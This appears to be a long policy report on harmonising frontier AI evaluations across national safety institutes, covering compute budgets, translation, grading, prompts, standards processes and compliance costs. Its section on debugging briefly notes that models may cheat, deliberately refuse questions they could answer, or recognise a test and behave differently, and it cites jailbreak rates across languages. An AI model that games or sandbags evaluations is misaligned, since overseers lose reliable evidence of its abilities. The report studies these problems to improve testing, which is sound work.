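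The study found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. The researchers also estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Two institutes that chose these budgets would get results for the same model that differ by a factor of about seven.

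Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. A low token limit therefore makes models look more alike than they are and progress look slower. For models from the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Other studies also find that the budget matters, but not that a larger one always helps. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that all of them kept improving up to 100 million tokens, though the gains shrank. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance plateaued as runs got longer. Making several attempts helped less than it could have, because the models were poor at identifying the correct one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, but that higher spending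 did not reliably improve results on a test of defensive security work.

UK AISI's explanation, which fits most of these results, is that extra computing helps where an agent can check its own work. The agent can see whether a program runs or whether an attempted break-in opens the file. It gets no such feedback on health questions, and on a health benchmark every model in the British study stopped improving within its usual budget.

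This makes it hard to write a token limit into an evaluation standard. The limit of 2.5 million tokens was generous for the models in the 2025 exercise but far too low for the best models a year later. A more durable rule would require evaluators to raise the budget until the score stops rising and to publish the intermediate scores. That would make tests more expensive. The British institute is working on ways to find the smallest budget that still gives an informative result and to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

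### Translation

A country may want to know how a model behaves in its own language, but translating a test can change what it measures. In the second exercise, one English prompt asked for help to "forge" someone's handwriting. The Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds harmless. Another prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the Malay translator changed it to "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" is not an English word.

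An accurately translated prompt can still fail to test what it was meant to test. Canada's annotators noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in their country, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. Testing agents adds a further problem, because evaluators must translate parts of the software as well as the instructions. In the Telugu tests of the third exercise, models sometimes converted a name back into English letters and then could not find it in a file that listed it in Telugu script.

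Such failures can make an incompetent model look safe. On tasks involving sensitive data, the weaker of the two agents scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi rather than better at spotting them, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

Other differences between languages are real. In Japan's analysis of the second exercise, jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Vij and colleagues found that when graders reached different verdicts in English and another language, the model had given a different answer in over 80% of cases. An English test is therefore poor evidence of how a model's safeguards work in Japanese, even if Japan trusts the foreign institute that ran it. To be useful to Japan, a foreign partner needs to be able to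 run the test in Japanese.

The pilot's multilingual benchmark shows how test design can add to such gaps. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the American team had used English worked examples for every language. Examples in each language might have narrowed the gap.

### Human and automated graders

It is harder for a program to check whether an answer about crime is harmful than whether a break-in succeeded, so evaluators often ask another AI model to grade the answer. In the second exercise, the AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements occurred when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

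Japan's figures show how much the choice of grader can matter. Each model gave 400 responses to the same set of Japanese prompts.

| | Unacceptable according to people | Unacceptable according to the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 (20%) | 41 (10%) |
| Model 2 | 30 (8%) | 11 (3%) |

The AI grader never rejected an answer that people had accepted, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's. It also reduced the measured difference between the models from about 13 percentage points to under 8. An institute using only the AI grader would still have ranked the models correctly, but it would have judged both to be safer and more alike than an institute using human graders would have.

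These figures may understate disagreement with the AI grader, because the people could see its verdicts before giving their own. The organisers hid the verdicts in the third exercise, and disagreement rose to 15–36% for one AI grader and 23–41% for another, depending on the language. Seah and colleagues suggest that AI graders are generally worse at grading agents than conversations, but caution that the two exercises are not directly comparable, because the models, risks, languages and amounts of data differed. Hiding the verdicts could also have contributed to the rise. Evaluators cannot simply adjust for leniency either, because both AI graders were stricter than people in Mandarin.

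Human reviewers also disagree. In the second exercise, one model gave similar answers in English and French about how to disable copyright protection. The English annotator thought the answer too vague to be useful, while the French annotator thought it detailed enough to act on. South Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Even the reported totals varied in the third exercise, where Canada's team gave one agent's English pass rate as 57.1% and France's gave it as 60%.

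The members concluded that they needed clearer grading rules and should settle borderline cases before testing. For results that will be used in other countries, institutes could also exchange a sample of answers that people have already graded. Each institute could then check its own graders against the sample and report how often their grades differed from the human ones.

### Identical scoring and identical prompts

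Institutes should agree on every detail of how they score a test, because once a model has given its answer, any difference in whether they count it as a success comes from the evaluators, not the model. The scoring program must still recognise a correct answer in whatever format a model gives it, or it will penalise models for their layout, as may have happened in the pilot.

The same prompt may suit one model and hold another back. Suppose two institutes test models X and Y on the forty practice networks, with 400 attempts for each model and prompt. One prompt tells the model to enter one command at a time, and the other tells it to write a complete script first. The numbers are invented.

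| | One command at a time | Complete script first | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 180 successes (45%) | 160 successes (40%) | 45% |
| Model Y | 120 successes (30%) | 220 successes (55%) | 55% |

If the institutes agree to use only the first prompt, their results will match: both will measure 45% for X and 30% for Y, and conclude that X is the better attacker. But a real attacker can try both prompts, and Y succeeds more often with the better one than X does with either. If the threshold is 50%, Y's developer should add safeguards, but neither institute would tell the developer to do so.

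The pilot's reading scores suggest that two institutes could easily rank the same models differently. A hypothetical model that scored 78 on SQuAD2.0 with either prompt would beat Llama under the British prompt, where Llama scored 73.3, but lose to it under the American prompt, where Llama scored 82.7.

Whether prompts should match depends on what the evaluators want to know. To check another institute's work, they need the same prompt, settings and budget, since any change could explain a different score. The same applies if they want to compare how models respond to a typical user's request. But to find out what each model can do, they should look for the prompt that suits it best. The Network's July 2026 guidance adopts this distinction.

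Tailored prompts create a new risk of unfairness. If an institute tries fifty prompts on one model and two on another, the scores will partly reflect the difference in effort. A fair comparison would give each model a similar amount of tuning time and a budget large enough for its score to level off. Evaluators should also tune the prompts on one set of tasks and report the score on another. Otherwise they may pick a prompt that happens to suit the tuning tasks and overstate what the model can do on other tasks.

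An institute that receives a foreign result can therefore check it in two stages. It first repeats the test exactly, and the two scores should differ only by chance. If they differ by more, one of the institutes has probably made a mistake like the one in the pilot. The receiving institute can then try its own prompts and a larger budget. If the score rises from 33% to 52%, the first institute made no mistake, but its result was only a lower bound. For a dangerous capability, the higher score should normally count, because it shows that someone can get the model to do the task. It should not count if the model cheated, for example by finding the answer online, so the institutes need to share their logs as well as their scores.

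## What the institutes have agreed and how it could become a standard

The Network's members learned from the joint tests which of evaluators' choices change a score. In 2026 they published two texts on how to make those choices, a page of principles in February and about eighteen pages of guidance in July. Both are voluntary, and neither requires a regulator to accept a test that follows it.

### The principles of February 2026

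The members worked out the principles at and after their San Diego meeting in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design or run it, and state that purpose in their report.
- They should explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test.
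- They should aim for a realistic estimate, which may mean the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of both the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts, even on a small budget.
- They should report each evaluation separately and describe the capability elicitation behind it.
- They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
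- They should give margins of error and design tests that resemble real use.
- They should consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently.

Three of the eight points are about what goes into a report. The other five let evaluators choose their own benchmarks, prompts and budgets, so countries A and B in the break-in example could follow all eight and still get different scores.

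The members and the AI companies at the meeting left five questions open. One is whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. The others are what to prioritise when money and staff are short, what information to share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

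The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that individual members have since published to three of these questions. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to decide first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Singapore's explains how to build realistic tests of whole systems. Canada's argues for openness about purposes and methods, but would withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. The Canadian post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, applies its principles to developers, governments and independent researchers, but notes that their disclosure habits differ. These are the views of individual institutes, not agreements of the Network. None of the three answers covers report templates, which would be the easiest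 thing for the members to standardise next.

### The guidance of July 2026

The Network's July guidance covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another AI model grades the answers. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators that use existing benchmarks, because a new evaluator will probably start with such tests. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the guidance should help organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

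Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help criminals attack computer networks. It first writes down this objective, since every later choice depends on it. It then defines the construct, the specific ability it will measure, which here might be answering expert questions about weaknesses in network software. It should also state in the definition what the test leaves out, such as the skill of carrying out an attack.

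Next, the evaluator looks for a benchmark that measures this construct. It should read some of the questions, check how answers are graded and consider whether the questions may have been in the models' training data. If the best models already answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Human experts' results are a useful comparison, because a score of 10% may be poor on one benchmark and impressive on another.

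The evaluator then writes a protocol, which sets out the questions, prompts, settings and scoring rules. The protocol should allow fair comparisons and resemble real use at a reasonable cost. The members could not say whether a cheaper version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice, so small evaluators and the developers who may have to pay them lack guidance on this point.

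For capability elicitation, the members recommend splitting the benchmark into three parts. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, tunes its prompts and settings on 70–80% of the benchmark, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The split guards against overstated scores but makes them less precise. With a benchmark of 400 questions, an evaluator might explore with 4, tune on 300 and score the model on 96. If the model answers about a third of the questions correctly, chance alone could put two institutes' scores about 13 percentage points apart, compared with about 6.5 if they used all 400 for the final score. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and note that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. They also let each evaluator make its own split, so two institutes could report scores on different questions from the same benchmark.

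The evaluator should begin with small trials to catch errors before running the full test. It should keep full logs of the model's answers and of any AI grader's decisions, and record the model version, the hosting company, the settings and the exact version of the test code. Another institute needs these details to repeat the test.

Evaluators keep debugging throughout. A model may cheat, refuse questions it could have answered, or notice it is being tested and behave differently. The hosting company may also be running a degraded copy of the model. Evaluators can prevent or catch many of these problems by cutting off internet access, reading transcripts and comparing their score with the developer's published one. But researchers have no established way to measure how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it, so evaluators can report only the cases they see.

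The guidance leaves out much of what governments most want to know. It does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes:

- safeguard testing, in which evaluators try to get around a model's protections;
- agents;
- tests that need experts to judge the model's work;
- propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, say, an internet search;
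- open-world evaluations, a newer field.

The break-in test falls outside the guidance because it uses an agent. The guidance also doesn't cover the most direct tests of whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon or deceive the people supervising it. The members say that many of the same practices apply to agents, and they plan to work on agents next.

### How far the agreement reaches

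The table places the two texts on the scale of six levels.

| Level | What the members have agreed | What each evaluator or government still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Definitions of more than twenty terms | Whether to use them in law |
| Report contents | What to record and explain | The format of the report |
| Test procedure | The order of steps and the settings to document | Benchmark, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget |
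| Scoring | The same criteria and graders for every model in a comparison | Which criteria, and how to combine repeated attempts |
| Threshold | Nothing | The score that requires action |
| Developer's response | Nothing | Safeguards, outside checks and delay |

The members agree most on vocabulary and reporting, and only partly on procedure and scoring. The guidance requires evaluators to document how they combine repeated attempts, but lets them choose the method that suits their purpose. Countries A and B could therefore still report 33% and 65% from the same 400 attempts. If they exchanged logs, each could recalculate the other's score. The members tell evaluators to keep these logs but do not require evaluators to share them.

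This makes a foreign test report easier to check, but a government would still need to check the score before accepting it.

### Agreement outside government

Developers, auditors and academics have also been looking for common methods through a project called Evals-Consensus. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Tidler, Mehrbakhsh, Martinez Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a preregistered Delphi study that draws on people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice.

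In a Delphi study, participants rate a list of proposals separately, see how the whole group answered and then rate the proposals again. The organisers usually keep the proposals that pass a preset level of agreement. The method stops one forceful participant from swaying the rest, but it favours proposals general enough for everyone to accept.

By June 2026 the project had held a public consultation and published its first guidance. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting the results, according to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Romero, Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). People and organisations from several sectors and many countries signed a statement of support.

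The advice on construction fills a gap in the Network's guidance, which matters because faulty tasks had already distorted some results in the third joint exercise. The signatures are weaker evidence of agreement, because a developer can endorse good documentation in general and still object to an auditor's request for its logs. The statement also does not commit any signatory to accept another's results.

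### From guidance to a standard

The July guidance draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated benchmark tests, which CAISI released for public comment early in 2026. The members took their three aims for a test protocol from the draft and refer readers to it for more detail at most steps. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also noted that the February consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. American methods can therefore spread to other countries without a treaty, though NIST AI 800-2 has no legal force even in the United States.

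NIST can take such work further through a consortium that collects advice from companies and universities. The consortium had about 280 members when NIST renamed it and changed its scope in 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including one on testing and evaluation and another on measurement science. NIST had published almost nothing about the consortium's earlier work, so outsiders could not tell how much influence its members had.

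NIST also writes "zero drafts", early versions of a standard that it hands to a standards body. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes them as a way to speed up standard-setting. Members of the standards body can still rewrite the text before they vote.

| Text | Who approves it | How long it takes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
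| Network guidance | The ten members | About seven months from the San Diego meeting | None |
| NIST AI 800-2 | NIST, after public comment | The Network still cited the first public draft in July 2026 | None |
| ISO/IEC standard | National standards bodies, with one vote per country | Usually about three years | None until a law or contract refers to it |
| CEN-CENELEC standard for the AI Act | European national standards bodies, with more weight for larger countries | The Commission asked for the first ones in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025; they were late | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal |
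| EU Code of Practice | The Commission, which assesses whether the code is adequate | About ten months of drafting | Developers may rely on it, but without a presumption of conformity |

An ISO/IEC draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The institutes have no vote, so their staff have to work through the national bodies that do. The United States votes through ANSI, a private organisation, and Britain through the British Standards Institution.

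Three years is a long time in AI testing, because a token limit can become far too low within a year. A formal standard would stay current longer if it left such numbers to guidance that evaluators can update.

World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards. But those rules apply to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service.

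European standards have the strongest legal effect, but the standards that are running late are for high-risk systems. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and developers can rely on the Code of Practice until those exist.

According to the Network's guidance, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the break-in example, internal validity means that the score reflects the model's skill and not a broken test machine. External validity means that success on the practice networks is evidence of how the model would do on real ones. The result is reproducible if another team can repeat the test and get a similar score. The guidance suggests practical ways to work towards all three, but it mentions the Code only in a footnote and does not state that following it proves compliance. The AI Office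 could declare that tests run in line with the guidance meet the Code's requirements on method, which would be much faster than waiting for a formal standard.

California's SB 53 offers another short route, because it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. A developer that promised to follow the Network's guidance would risk a fine for breaking that promise, though it could avoid the risk by promising less.

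### British, American and European positions

Britain has the most ambitious plans. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told business leaders in New York that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", Business Standard reported. His government has put this ahead of a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain therefore has no rules of that kind for foreign developers to meet, but also none to offer in exchange for recognition of British tests.

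Burnham hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four principles: people should be able to control AI systems, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. Two countries could agree to all four principles and still test models in completely different ways.

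The AI Security Institute is supposed to provide the technical detail in proposed international standards, which it is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. In October, the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it did not want to impose requirements on developers, but hoped to establish good practice that could "later inform formal technical standards". It also warned that some risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model, so a standard that covers only tests before release would miss them. It named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI, among its partners.

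The timetable is slow compared with the problem. The leaders' summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Little is likely to happen in Miami either. Britain is expected to avoid any substantial move there and begin private talks instead, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. One person familiar with the discussions suggested something like a coalition of the willing.

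A coalition could go ahead without the United States, but most of the leading developers are American. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". It also reported that Washington had lifted a temporary block on British testing of new American models.

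The American government accepts common methods of measurement. NIST wrote in February that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The institutes are therefore more likely to agree on procedure and scoring than on thresholds, because a shared method does not by itself require an American company to do anything.

At home, the White House has chosen voluntary commitments, and leading developers signed an accord with Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Both dates fall long before the Manchester summit. If auditors start work under American standards, companies will have a reason to prefer those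 standards in any later international agreement. However, standards for internal controls would make test scores comparable only if they also covered how companies run their tests.

The EU already has binding rules and its own bodies to interpret them. Romero and colleagues report that the Commission has appointed the independent experts of its scientific panel, whose tasks include developing methods for assessing risk. The AI Office can contribute to the Network's guidance and use it, but a test must still meet the AI Act's requirements. The EU could cooperate most simply if other countries adopted methods that already satisfy the Code. That would suit developers who sell in Europe, but it would be harder to present in Washington as anything but European regulation.

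### China's absence from the Network

China is not part of the Network's agreements. Chinese evaluators can use the July guidance, which is public, and Network members can test Chinese models that anyone can download. But Chinese institutions did not help choose the methods, so the Network's members have no assurance that a Chinese test report will follow those methods. A developer that sells in both China and the West must expect to test its models twice.

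Chinese rules already set a threshold. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, providers of generative AI services must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Its list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values". Another country could copy the sampling method, but a democracy is unlikely to accept that definition of a failed answer.

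China votes on ISO/IEC standards, so a testing method that passes through those committees could win Chinese support that the Network's guidance lacks. China also belongs to the G20, which could approve the Manchester Compact only if both China and the United States agreed. The G20 does not include Singapore, which ran much of the Network's joint testing, or Kenya.

The United Nations has a dialogue on AI governance that is open to all its members. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead its discussion of safe and secure AI, argues that countries already have a plan for dealing with the risks (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). The United States and China have also held direct talks. After one round in September 2026, OpenAI published proposals for international safety standards, including new ways to track the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions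 (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). The proposals do not bind either government, and OpenAI would benefit from standards that suit its own methods.

Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs essay, Trager (2026) proposes a new international body for AI standards, modelled partly on the boards that set rules for global finance. Those boards generally rely on national governments to put their rules into law, so the two countries could join a similar body without giving a foreign regulator power over their companies. They would still have to trust each other's test results, and Trager attributes the weakness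 of their safety talks so far to mutual distrust.

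## What compliance costs consist of and how differing rules add to them

Supporters of common AI standards often argue that the standards would save money. *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce's summary of its policy paper, lists higher compliance costs among the effects of divergent AI rules but gives no figures. The chamber represents companies that would benefit from lower costs. A developer's potential savings depend on how much it spends on compliance and how much of that spending it repeats because rules differ.

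### The parts of the cost

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might sidestep the EU's AI Act, splits compliance into understanding the law and then doing the development work to satisfy it. Compliance costs for a developer of advanced models are easier to understand when divided further.

| Part | Example | When it recurs | What a second jurisdiction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
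| Testing | Running the break-in test and reading the logs | With each new model | Nothing if it accepts the result; up to a full repeat if it doesn't |
| Documentation | A risk framework; a report on each model | Framework: occasional updates. Report: each model | The same facts in another format |
| Legal work | Working out which models and incidents the law covers | Mostly at the start, then when the law changes | Separate advice |
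| Permanent staff | People on call to report incidents | All the time | More deadlines and contacts |
| Outside review | The evaluator's fee and secure access to the model | With each new model or each year | A second evaluator, unless it recognises the first |
| Delay | Holding a release until reviewers finish | With each release | Nothing if the reviews run at the same time |

Compliance costs include only spending that the rule causes. If a developer would have run the break-in test anyway to decide whether its model was safe to release, the 400 attempts add nothing to its compliance cost, but writing them up for the AI Office does. A less careful developer that would have skipped the test has a higher compliance cost because it must count both the test and the write-up.

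Once a law is in force, nobody can observe what a developer would have done without it. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said it would "not require many changes" from what most AI companies already do. As the sponsor, Bores has an obvious reason to say so, but if he is right, most of the testing that RAISE covers is not a compliance cost, because developers would do it anyway.

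Some costs also fall sharply after the first year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that California officially estimated a privacy rule on risk assessments would take each company 120 hours in the first year and 18–36 hours in each later year. Testing costs for advanced models don't follow this pattern, because much of the work starts again with each release. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.1 by September.

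### A formula for several jurisdictions

Let T be the cost of testing a model for one jurisdiction, including any outside review. Let L be the local cost in each jurisdiction, such as legal advice and filling in its forms, and n the number of jurisdictions. The repeat share, r, is the fraction of testing for one jurisdiction that the developer must repeat for another. Then:

total = nL + T[1 + (n − 1)r]

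The developer pays a local cost, L, in every jurisdiction. It pays the full testing cost, T, once, and then a fraction r of T in each of the other n − 1 jurisdictions. If T is €1 million, L is €0.2 million, n is 3 and r is 0.5, local costs come to €0.6 million and testing to €2 million, for a total of €2.6 million. If the three governments accept one another's test results in full, r falls to 0 and the total to €1.6 million.

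The €0.6 million in local costs remains even if governments agree fully on testing, and it grows with every country the developer enters. With ten jurisdictions and no repeated tests, local costs would make up €2 million of a €3 million total. To reduce them, governments would have to agree on report formats and deadlines or let developers submit one filing for all jurisdictions.

A common standard can also raise T. If the three governments agreed on a more thorough test that cost €2 million, the developer would pay €2.6 million even with no repeats, the same as before. It would get a better test but save nothing. This could easily happen with agents, because the best models reach their full performance only with large computing budgets.

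No published measurement of r for AI evaluation appears to exist. It may be low under current law, since none of the three regimes requires developers to repeat a test for each report. Most duplicate testing therefore probably comes from institutes that choose to run their own tests. That would change if more governments required outside testing and did not accept results from other countries.

### Estimates of what AI rules cost

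The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) contains the most detailed estimate for advanced models, but also the oldest. It estimates the cost of complying with a draft of the AI Act that the European Parliament favoured during negotiations, and counts only work beyond what developers already did.

| | Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Model trained with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
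| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €0.8 million | about €1.4 million |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal figure for the smaller model covers the cost of five extra employees for three months on San Francisco salaries. The Future Society assumed that this work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in training. External evaluations had no market price because academics and nonprofits were doing most of them, so The Future Society relied on experts and on comparable costs in other regulated industries. It also allowed for a developer failing its first external evaluation and paying for a second.

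Even if three jurisdictions each made the developer repeat everything, the cost for the larger model would be about €4.2 million, or 0.2% of the investment. If the evaluations count as T and the documentation as L, ending all repetition would cut that to about €2.1 million, a saving of roughly 0.1% of the investment.

These percentages look small partly because the investment is so large. About €1.9 billion of the €2 billion for the larger model is for chips and other hardware, which a company can reuse for later models. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to California's bill, puts the cost of a training run at the law's size threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars. For an $80 million run, €1.4 million would be nearly 2% of the cost, and three times that amount would be over 5%.

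The Future Society wanted stricter rules than those under negotiation and used the low percentages to argue for them. It chose several cautious assumptions, but its figure for internal evaluations covers only salaries. It leaves out computing, which was a minor expense when most tests were lists of questions but no longer is. The law has also changed since, so the estimate is best read as a rough guide to what developers might have paid under a 2023 draft.

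More recent estimates are weaker. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the EU's Code of Practice gives no figure for compliance costs and says only that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as the cost of enforcing the bill's whistleblower protections. There seems to be no comparable estimate of what SB 53 costs developers.

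For RAISE, Rinehart asked several leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost about $210,000 to $560,000. These figures are chatbot estimates rather than records of company spending, and the American Enterprise Institute published them in an article opposing the bill. The chatbots also read a version of the bill that required regular outside audits, which the final law does not.

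Official estimates of compliance costs can also be unreliable. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take at most fifteen companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart calculates that this is 333 hours per company, but it would be 1,000 if only five companies had to report. Trade associations said the total was far too low, though their members would have had to do the reporting. Congress's audit office has found that some estimates of this kind were much too high and others much too low, including one that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

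*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats much higher estimates, that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, or up to 17% of a system's total cost. The 17% figure comes from a 2021 study that predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it does not measure what OpenAI or Google pays to comply with the Code.

### What an evaluation costs now

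Evaluators have measured the cost of running tests much more carefully than anyone has the cost of AI laws. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, using nine models and nine benchmarks. They spent about $40,000 on computing, or less than $2 per attempt, not including the researchers' time.

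Costs vary widely around the average. In Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation prices, the most expensive run of a single benchmark on the leaderboard cost $2,829. On a test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. In a separate study, Exgentic, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between set-ups. Hugging Face attributes this to the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. But Exgentic compared five models as well as five agent designs, as *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes, so some of the variation may come from the models' prices.

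*Work Agents* (2026), a review of research on agents, cites a study in which the same model cost very different amounts to run under different test software, even when its success rates were close. Two governments that agree on a benchmark but do not specify the test software could therefore impose very different costs on developers.

Reliable results cost more because evaluators have to repeat the test. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that about 54% of the variation in its agents' scores was noise between runs of the same set-up. Hugging Face calculates that running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can cut the computing needed for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the best reduction so far for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

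The price of testing the newest models has also risen. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, spent about $2,200 running a single benchmark on Claude Fable 5, the most it had ever paid. Its full set of tests cost $9,940 on Fable 5 and $4,970 on the earlier Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reported that the company had spent $109 testing GPT-4o. The company changes its tests over time, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but these changes alone are unlikely to explain a ninety-fold increase.

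Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, while the price of running the best models on a benchmark rises by a factor of three to eighteen. New models cost more to test mainly because they are larger and write out much longer reasoning. Safety evaluators can't wait for prices to fall, because they need to know what the best model can do before its release.

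The cost per task doesn't rise with every new model, though. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's overall score in September 2026 at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. On an earlier version of the same tests, Artificial Analysis also found that raising Fable 5.1 from its second-highest effort setting to its highest added one point to its score and 38% to the cost per task.

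In the break-in test, a model has 400 attempts with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each, so it could use up to a billion tokens. At Fable 5's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, that would cost up to $10,000. A limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget in the British study of computing budgets, would raise the maximum to $200,000. Discounts for text that the model has already read could cut this by up to 90%, but the model's output costs five times as much as input. A full safety assessment includes many such tests. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

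Most of these figures are based on the prices customers pay. A developer testing its own model pays only for the computing, so a repeat test costs it less than it costs an outside evaluator who has to buy access.

Shared tools have already saved evaluators some work. Before Kapoor and colleagues built common software for their leaderboard, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week. They report that it now takes hours and that the software also prevents common errors. This is the closest thing to a measured saving from standardisation in AI evaluation, but the figure comes from the software's developers and covers only setup, not the cost of running the test.

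A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model because earlier testers published only a final score. Hugging Face argues that reusing results would save more than every method of shortening tests if each expensive result served two users. Its article offers no calculation for this, and it promotes a format for sharing results that its authors' coalition developed. Still, governments face the same obstacle when they receive only a final score from abroad.

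### Evidence from cybersecurity rules

Evaluation prices have been measured, but claims about what differing AI laws add to them are mostly assertions. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), an essay by a law student, says that large companies can afford a compliance team for each jurisdiction, while mid-sized ones must either leave some markets or accept legal risk. This is plausible, but the essay has no cost data.

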